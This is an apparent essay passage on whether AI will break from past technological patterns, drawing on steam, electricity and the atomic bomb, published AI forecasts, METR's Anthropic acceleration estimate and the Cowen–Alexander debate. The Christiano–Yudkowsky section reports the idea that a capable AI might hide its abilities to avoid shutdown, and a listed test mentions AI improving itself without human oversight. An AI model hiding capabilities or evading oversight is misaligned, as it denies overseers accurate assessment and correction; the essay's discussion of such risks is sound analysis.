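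The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order materials moved through the plant. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest. But getting these benefits required building a new factory or rebuilding an old one, and few companies had reason to do so while their existing plants were still serviceable. Purchased electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914 to 1917, as large power stations replaced small ones and utilities extended their networks.

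Rising wages also played a part. Before the First World War, more than a million Europeans had been arriving in the United States each year. The war and then new laws ended this mass immigration, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labor more efficiently just as electricity gave them new ways to do it. David and Wright think this combination made the 1920s exceptional.

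Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a general cause such as electricity rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more. This evidence covers whole industries, and *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out that the destruction of census records has made it difficult to measure what happened in individual factories. The surge also looks smaller when measured by output per hour of work, which Devine (1983) found grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent afterwards.

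In the late 1980s, economists wondered why productivity was growing so slowly while computers were improving so quickly. David argued in *Computer And Dynamo* that the history of the dynamo was directly relevant to this puzzle. He made the comparison several years before American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, so later events provide an unusually fair test of it. The comparison was a good guide to the delay but a poor guide to how long the benefits would last. The 1990s surge faded after about ten years, whereas David and Wright credit the surge of the 1920s with helping to begin an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

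*Engines of Power* (2021) finds that electrical inventions also took many decades to spread through military branches, and that countries with a strong electrical industry and skilled workers gained the most.

The case shows that organizations may have to redesign their work around AI before it makes them much more productive. This is a strong point for the continuity answer, and people who describe AI as a "normal technology" rely on it. Electricity also looked disappointing in 1900, so early disappointment with AI would not prove that its effects will be small. The comparison is limited because electric motors could not plan a factory. An AI system that could redesign a company's work, or write the software needed to do so, might shorten the delay. The delay would shrink less where companies had to wait for new buildings, new laws or customers' trust.

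### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the power of the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 times that of the same weight of TNT. According to Grace, the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump mainly to a different source of energy. Ordinary explosives get their energy from rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside the nucleus.

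Cost per unit of explosive power shows no clear jump. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that each additional bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki cost about $335 million and had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT:

$335 million ÷ 20,000 tons = about $16,800 per ton

TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including the bomb's development cost, spread over the nine bombs made by 1946, raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 a ton. These estimates are rough because the bomb's price comes from a remark a pilot made to an admiral, and the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

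AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they work hard to find every small improvement. But in 1945 the number of flights needed to deliver explosives mattered as well as their cost. Dropping 20,000 tons of TNT from planes that carried ten tons each would have taken 2,000 flights, while one plane with an atomic bomb could do the same damage, or close to it. A forecaster who chose cost as the most sensible measure would have missed this change, which transformed military strategy.

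The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is often cited as an expert who failed to foresee this. On September 11, 1933, he reviewed research on splitting and transforming atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester. The journal Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), recorded his warning that hopes of getting power from this work were "the merest moonshine."

Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, describes the remark as reasonable in context. Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a particle accelerator, which would have been far too inefficient as a source of power. He also understood how much energy the nucleus held. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* notes that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. The report in Nature also mentioned the neutron, which would make that release possible, and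 predicted that it would prove "a very powerful weapon of research."

That year, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had left Germany for London, thought of using neutrons to start a chain reaction, the self-multiplying process that Fermi later set off in Chicago. According to AI Impacts, by 1934 he had patented the idea and foreseen its use in explosives, and by 1936 the British War Office had agreed to keep the patent secret. But Szilard did not know which element would sustain such a reaction.

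Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how scientists overlooked fission, the splitting of atoms, for four years. In 1934 Fermi's team split uranium atoms but thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the atoms might be splitting, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. Until then, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau are known to have thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw this possibility within about a week of one another. By the end of April, the *New York Times* was discussing the possibility of huge explosions.

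Rutherford was right about the methods he was discussing but wrong about the future. Szilard predicted the future correctly before he had a way to bring it about. Neither could have learned much by studying the progress of explosives. The useful evidence came from physics, where the discovery of fission turned a remote possibility into an obvious one within weeks.

The first bombs came less than seven years after Hahn's discovery, even though the United States made little progress for about three of those years. Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, in a letter that Physics World dates to August 2, 1939. Roosevelt supported the work, but the committee in charge was badly run, and its head filed away an important British report without showing it to the scientists. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project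 as in the previous three. At its peak, the project employed one in a thousand Americans.

The scientists also made mistakes about how to build the bomb, even though they knew that a breakthrough was possible. The Americans spent two years considering a design that used slow neutrons, until the British told them that it would fizzle. The Americans also gave up on centrifuges for separating the kind of uranium they needed. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the machines became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

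An abrupt advance in a technology can affect some areas quickly and others slowly. Nuclear weapons changed military strategy almost at once, because a war between major powers could destroy the winner as well as the loser. Civilian life changed much less, and nuclear power, which uses the same reaction, supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity today.

The nuclear case gives people who follow AI a reason to study what might be possible in principle, as well as how fast existing systems are improving. Smooth past progress is little reassurance if researchers have good reason to think a much better method exists. But while physicists could measure the energy in a nucleus long before anyone released it, nobody has a comparable measurement of how capable an AI system could become, or of how close researchers are to a discovery like fission.

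Ord lists other differences: AI is not a weapon, companies may do more of the work than governments, and the major powers are not on the brink of total war. He uses the history of the bomb to identify dangers and strategies worth considering, but does not expect events to unfold the same way again.

### Recent comparisons with AI

Economists often class AI with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three usual criteria for such a technology: it has uses in many industries, continues to improve, and makes other innovations possible. AI meets all three, but this doesn't show how fast its effects will come. Steam also meets them, yet it took about a century to have its greatest effect on productivity, while electricity took roughly forty years. David and Wright worried in 1999 that economists had listed so many general-purpose technologies,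 from the waterwheel to the laser, that the concept was "getting out of hand."

The class can also make a forecast seem better supported than it is. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, similar to the increases that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The similarity makes the estimate sound reasonable, but it does not show that AI would produce the gain for the same reasons or that the gain would stop there.

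*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that AI is spreading much faster than farming or industry did. Those revolutions began in particular regions and kinds of work, while AI can reach almost every industry at once through existing digital networks. This difference weakens any forecast that simply copies the pace of steam. But a factory could install electric motors years before it reorganized production around them, so a technology can be adopted quickly and still raise productivity slowly.

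The delays for steam, electricity and the bomb measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that technologies now take effect much faster. For steam and electricity, the delay is the time until a large effect on productivity across an economy or industry. For the bomb, it is the time until a first working device, built with wartime spending. Nuclear energy has still not had an effect on productivity like that of steam.

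Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and to earlier computers in how it spreads. He also notes that AI models can spread far more easily than nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large factories. Using different precedents for different questions is more sensible than looking for a single best match, and it resembles Simon's later view that several kinds of change can happen at once.

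Makrehchi concludes that history contains no true singularities, because societies eventually adapted to every past change through new rules and institutions. His examples include the Black Death, printing, nuclear weapons and the exchange of people, plants and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. This conclusion depends on whose history he considers. European states adapted to the changes after 1492, but disease and conquest killed most of the people then living in the Americas and destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires.

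He is on firmer ground when he asks what evidence would show that AI had left the familiar pattern. He proposes five tests:

- whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform
- whether AI systems substantially improve their own training or use without human oversight
- whether audits and other safeguards still reduce harm
- whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress
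- whether workers, schools and laws can adapt within years, or face overwhelming change within months

The most important difference between AI and all four historical cases is that AI might be able to improve itself. Earlier technologies did contribute to their own progress. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and steam-powered tools helped make better engines. But people still had to think of each improvement, and there were only so many skilled engineers. If AI systems could think of the improvements themselves, the technology might advance much faster than any of these cases would suggest, even if the old delays in adopting it remained.

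## What AI forecasts and current evidence show

Premise 3, that an AI transition may be a break, depends mainly on this prospect of AI that improves itself. Researchers disagree about how much self-improvement would speed up AI progress, and about how soon faster progress would change anything outside the AI companies. Some have published detailed forecasts, a few of which can now be compared with events.

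### Why better AI might change the economy slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did.

They divide technological change into four steps. Researchers invent new methods, such as language models. Companies turn the methods into products. People and businesses adopt the products. Finally, organizations, customs and laws change to make full use of them. A method can improve suddenly without speeding up the later steps, so there could be a discontinuity in a measure of AI capability without one in the economy.

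Safety concerns slow some of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 ways organizations use statistical predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as judging the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old techniques. Newer models are harder to check before use. A program from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis, so the test data already contained part of the answer.

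Learning from the real world also takes time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more data, but this took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Even when people adopt AI, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. A September 2025 follow-up in the two researchers' newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, noted that almost a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT's "thinking"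 models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

This evidence is strongest for hospitals, courts and roads, where errors can cause serious harm and outsiders set the rules. It is weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own work before anyone else has it, which nearly eliminates the usual delay between development and first use. Computers can also check many of the results automatically.

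Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI cannot remove most limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie in the outside world. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) presents the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind makes future effects very different from past ones. The case for continuity therefore cannot rule out premise 3, because it holds only if no such discontinuity happens.

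### A break that begins inside AI companies

The best-known scenario of such a break is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In the scenario, a leading company's AI learns to do all of the company's programming and then its research, so each new system takes less time to develop than the last. The company goes from automated programming to superintelligence within 2027.

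The title of *AI 2027* made the forecast look more definite than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match humans generally, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think one year is more likely than any other and that the event will probably happen later, because the chances for all the later years add up.

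The group has since published regular revisions. One milestone it tracks is the "automated coder," an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way to estimate the date. They begin with how much AI currently speeds up programmers. If it doubles their speed, the speedup is 2, and the gain over working without AI is 1. They assume that this gain doubles at a steady pace until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

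months left = doubling time × log₂[(target speedup − 1) ÷ (current speedup − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speedup minus 1. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the speedup would reach 20 in spring 2028.

The current speedup is very uncertain. When Anthropic, a leading AI company, surveyed its staff in April 2026, they reported an average speedup of 4 times. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Using 1.04 in the formula delays the date by only about two years, to the spring of 2030. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten has nearly the same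 effect. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the gain will keep growing exponentially, and the evidence for that covers only a short period. It includes staff surveys in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months.

This method also extends a past pattern. It predicts a break in the history of work and economic growth by assuming that a recent trend in programming will continue. Narayanan and Kapoor instead extend the much longer record of how technologies spread. The disagreement is mainly about which past pattern will continue, the difficulty Goodman raised with "grue."

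### Whether a slower boom would come first

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the world, but they disagree about how much warning people will get. They debated this at length in late 2021, and Scott Alexander summarized the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Christiano made the testable prediction that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

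Output now grows by a little under 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The four-year doubling must be "complete" before the one-year doubling begins, because any four-year period that includes the one-year doubling would also show output at least doubling. If growth went straight from 3 percent a year to 100 percent, Christiano would be wrong. If it rose to 10, 15, 25 and 40 percent in successive years, output would more than double over those four years, and he would be right even if output doubled again in the fifth.

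He expects this because anyone who can build a very powerful machine could probably have built a slightly worse one earlier, and the worse one would already have been valuable. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. He still gave about a one in three chance that the change would come faster than his test allows.

Yudkowsky answers that progress can look smooth once someone has found the right measure, even if it did not look smooth to the people it affected. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first airplane that could fly at all, not a larger version of one that had failed. The airplane is not a very good example, because it took years of gradual improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. The atomic bomb is a better one, because no weaker nuclear bomb came first.

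He also doubts that useful early systems would show up in economic output. Governments could delay approval of self-driving cars for years after the cars worked, but a dangerous AI would not wait for approval. A capable AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to shut it down. In either case, economic growth would look ordinary until shortly before the abrupt change.

Much of the debate concerned the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Animal brains have been evolving for some 500 million years, and one line of apes developed into people who could build nuclear reactors in only the last seven million. If AI progressed in the same proportions, a field that began in the mid-1950s would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year, which is too fast for Christiano's test.

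Christiano replied that evolution did not select for technological ability, so it left easy improvements unmade. AI companies want useful systems and will make such improvements as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. Its sales jump when it opens a sales department, but a company that cared about profit would never have gone without one.

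Yudkowsky accepted that this would change the curve somewhat. He pointed out that brains adapted to chipping stone axes turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering, so a modest change in design can produce many abilities at once. Alexander concluded that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight, because it is a single case and Christiano identified a relevant difference between it and AI.

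Even Christiano's slower path would be a large change in the growth rate. Nobody has lived in a world economy that grew by 19 percent a year, so both sides of this debate support premise 3. They disagree about how useful experience would be once the change began. If Christiano is right, people will have several years of fast growth to learn from before the fastest growth arrives, but if Yudkowsky is right, they will learn very little about the break from the years just before it.

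### Limits on runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the most extreme version of the forecast. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect self-improving AI to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people within a short time. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims of such unusual growth need correspondingly strong evidence.

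Thorstad gives several reasons why growth would slow. One is that researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 new drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the progress in computer chips from a given amount of research fell eighteenfold, and the industry maintained Moore's law only by spending far more. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so an AI that replaced the fisherman would still be left with the harder ones.

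A single slow step can also limit the whole process, as waiting for factories did in the example of the chip researchers. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of the time become almost instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the process becomes only about ten times faster. For AI, the slow steps might include building chip factories and power plants. Physical limits also make chips harder to improve, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

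Thorstad's last objection is that computing power has grown much faster than what computers can do with it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

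This last point depends heavily on the scale. In the Elo system for rating chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale measures intelligence, so the chess record cannot show whether intelligence has grown slowly or quickly.

Thorstad also examines the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers will build proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers notes that Alan Turing was only modestly better than an average person in design ability, yet helped create the computer. Thorstad answers that one success early in a field, when easy discoveries are plentiful, is not evidence that the gains will continue. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

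These objections count strongly against a curve that rises to infinity, and the failure of von Foerster's population formula, which Thorstad cites, supports them. They count less against premise 3, because a break requires far less growth than that. Thorstad himself says that falling returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. And if slow steps limited AI research to ten times its former speed, researchers could still complete a decade of work in a year.

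### Which way the forecasts have missed

Forecasters with no stake in either scenario have sometimes expected AI progress to be much slower than it was. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One surprise cannot prove that a low probability was unreasonable, but the experts' forecast deserves more credit because it was nearly four times as high.

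Other forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped found the field of AI, hoped that ten people could make significant progress toward machine intelligence in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI researchers have repeatedly mistaken the next advance for the last one needed to reach general intelligence. Each time a program passes a test that once seemed to require general intelligence, people discover how much of general intelligence the test didn't measure.

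In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like." Alexander, who was working with Kokotajlo at the time, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the forecast's date could take it for a somewhat garbled history of the following four years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with both of them, also call the technical predictions "eerily accurate," but say the predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

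*AI 2027* has done somewhat worse on timing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take ten months would take about fifteen. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates 70 to 90 percent and lists the clearest misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario said it would, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had barely moved. The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how it averages them, but it published errors that count against its case.

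Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions. Many underestimated how quickly AI would improve on narrow technical tests with clear answers, while forecasts that predicted change too soon often concerned general ability or effects on society. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the tasks easiest to test are the least like real professional work. But the pattern comes from a few famous forecasts, and people are more likely to remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong.

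Forecasts of advanced AI still differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

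The forecasts differ partly because they cover different milestones. AI could take over AI research long before it outperformed nearly all lawyers and teachers, and forecasters disagree about how quickly one would lead to the other. The forecasts also come from different months. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of his group. The main reason for the change was a new estimate from METR.

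### Signs of a break and signs of continuity

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on November 5, 2026. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the main figures. METR combined many test results into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year for Anthropic's models before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8.

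METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August they had found that events were behind the scenario's schedule, but that comparison averaged many measures, while this one covers only how much AI speeds up its own development.

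The estimate has weaknesses. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The tests mostly have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic's models began improving faster but did not jump to a higher level. By AI Impacts' method, a gain of 29 points in a year equals about 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, so the models would be 0.9 years ahead of the old trend after one year. At a constant 29 points a year, they would need about eleven years to get ten years ahead, the smallest jump that AI Impacts recorded. People who expect a break in the trend care about this finding because they do not expect the rate to stay constant.

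Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks more dramatic. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as design work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. But the index has no results from before 2025, so nobody can say how far this gain departs from an earlier trend. Counting only the projects that meet a professional's standard can also exaggerate a change. If the agents' work on many projects had been just below that standard, a modest improvement would have pushed all of it over.

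Other figures show much less change. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. US output per hour of work rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at the low end of the range for the past two years. Census Bureau surveys show that about a quarter of American businesses use AI and that the share is rising gradually.

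| Measure | Latest finding | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on METR's combined score | About 29 points a year, up from 15 | Probably faster |
| Freelance projects that AI does as well as a professional | 41.3%, up from 2.5% | No earlier trend |
| Google DeepMind's internal measure of AI capability | Steady rise | Little change |
| US output per hour of work | Up 2.1% in a year | Little change |
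| US businesses that use AI | About a quarter | Gradual rise |

Anthropic's and DeepMind's findings are the hardest to reconcile, because both concern the speed of AI progress. The companies use different measures, and Anthropic may have got more out of its own models. DeepMind's position is also less clear than its report suggests. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind leader, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. For now, the evidence of an abrupt change in the pace of research comes mainly from Anthropic.

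The economic figures are consistent with fast progress in AI. The national gain in productivity is roughly the share of work hours in which people use AI multiplied by the share of time it saves in those hours. If people came to use AI in 10 percent of work hours and it halved the time each task took, output per hour would rise by about 5 percent. Over five years, that would add only about one percentage point a year to growth. Better models mainly increase the time saved, while wider use depends on training, trust, regulation and the reorganization of work, much as electricity's effect on factories did.

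Many people have hardly noticed AI's progress in their daily lives. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote in September, after a few weeks away from work, that AI was still "a rounding error in everyday life." The historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable (Vinsel, 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). Both are personal impressions, but they are consistent with the business surveys.

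### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Most of these figures are no help in choosing between the two views, because each side expected what the other cites as evidence. Likewise, a participant who draws a ball that is equally common in both urns cannot tell from it whether the computer has switched. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving quickly, and have said that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their account. *AI 2027* has the break start inside one company, which is consistent with national productivity looking ordinary at first.

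AI's slow diffusion so far is also weak evidence about what kind of technology it is. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This limited objection is sound, because a transition can begin slowly and speed up later.

The two sides make different predictions about what happens when AI takes over research tasks. In 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development AI was doing. In a reply, Narayanan argued that a company can automate most tasks without automating the whole process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. Narayanan's example was software, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, but they released new versions only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users.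 People still had to do the work between the tasks, such as deciding what to build, which is hard to specify well enough to hand over. Narayanan expects the same in most cognitive jobs, even if AI eventually does every task that someone can define.

METR's estimate counts against part of this argument. If AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, automation has already sped up progress in at least one place, and in the field where a feedback loop matters most. But people may still be a bottleneck, since Anthropic's researchers were still directing the work.

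Open-ended research would be a better test, because its goals are vague and no computer can check the answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If agents' papers began to pass review while progress at several companies kept accelerating, Narayanan's condition for abandoning the framework would nearly be met. If the papers kept failing while scores on checkable tests kept rising, the faster progress that METR found would look more like a gain in one kind of work than the start of a general break.

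## What to conclude when no precedent fits

Tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research may take years to settle this dispute, and governments, companies and workers have to make decisions about AI before then. In March 2023, Tyler Cowen argued that society should go ahead with AI even though nobody can predict where it will lead.

### Cowen's argument

The essay, which Cowen wrote for Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded, makes roughly this argument:

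1. Hardly anyone now alive has lived through truly radical technological change.
2. AI will be such a change.
3. Nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels.
4. So nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, and every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction.
5. The long period of stability is ending anyway, so society should go ahead with AI and try to get something in return.

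The claim about living memory is mainly about Americans. Cowen makes exceptions for people who remember the Second World War or were drafted to fight in Korea or Vietnam, and says everyone else has lived in a bubble "outside of history." Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as radical change. In a later interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he said he had already lived in two worlds, one before the internet and one after.

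Cowen calls existential risk, the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, a distant possibility, like every other future people imagine. He does not try to refute the arguments for it. He thinks debating them makes people too gloomy, because an ending is much easier to describe than the many adjustments that keep a society working.

He expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He answers that they cannot stay on the ground, because the old stability will not last. He adds that AI could bring immense benefits and prolong American leadership, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement to wait. He still supports AI safety work and has funded some of it.

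### Using history to argue against prediction

Cowen uses history to argue that nobody can use history to predict AI's long-term effects. This can be consistent, because past forecasts can show us how reliable forecasters are without showing us what will happen. If a thousand forecasts of the weather six months ahead have failed, we have good reason to distrust the next one.

His evidence is thin, though, because he names three technologies and doesn't count the forecasts people made about them. Other technologies surprised people less. Erasmus Darwin foresaw steam-powered boats and vehicles in 1791, and physicists realized within weeks of the discovery of fission that it might lead to a bomb.

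In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg suggests that inventions may be easier to predict than their social effects. Writers in the 1950s expected video calls and wider use of plastics by 2000, but they also expected a housewife to do the shopping and cleaning. A commenter replied that the technical predictions were poor too, since they included waterproof furniture she would clean with a hose and plastic dishes she would melt down the drain. Weinberg allowed that people may be equally bad at both kinds of prediction. He also remarked that Cowen was making a bold prediction himself when he said that AI would disrupt most people's lives and be as unpredictable as printing.

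Cowen is less consistent when he uses the same history to reassure people. He says that fire and printing did more good than harm, and he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. But if we cannot predict AI's effects from the history of printing, we can hardly use that history to predict whether they will be good on balance.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander was unsure how Cowen concluded from uncertainty that we should go ahead, so he considered several possibilities.

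Cowen might mean that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, so anyone who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence. Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has a base rate for such visits, but that does not make the ship safe. A forecaster could compare AI with a hundred major inventions that did not wipe out humanity, or with the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human-like one and, by Alexander's account, wiped it out. Cowen gave no reason to prefer the first comparison.

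Cowen might instead mean that there are so many possible futures that each one is unlikely. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead, and if there were a hundred such possibilities, the chance that they would kill everyone might seem to be only 1 percent. But anyone could lower that figure by thinking up more harmless visitors. The same method can also hide a danger, because if AI could cause a disaster in a hundred different ways, each could be unlikely even though a disaster of some kind was likely.

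Cowen might instead mean that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when, he says, doctors treated a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Someone totally uncertain about life in 2050 would then give 50 percent to each of three statements: AI has killed everyone, AI has made people much richer, and people live much as they do now. No two of these can be true together, so their probabilities cannot add up to 150 percent. Norton warned about this kind of error when he objected to turning ignorance into probabilities. Alexander does not apply the rule to AI. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33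 percent, after what he describes as a lot of thought.

### What engineers can predict

People can judge some dangers without predicting the whole future. An engineer can warn that a reactor design may overheat without knowing how nuclear power will affect politics or family life. Similarly, before a company releases an AI system, researchers can test whether it follows instructions or hides its mistakes.

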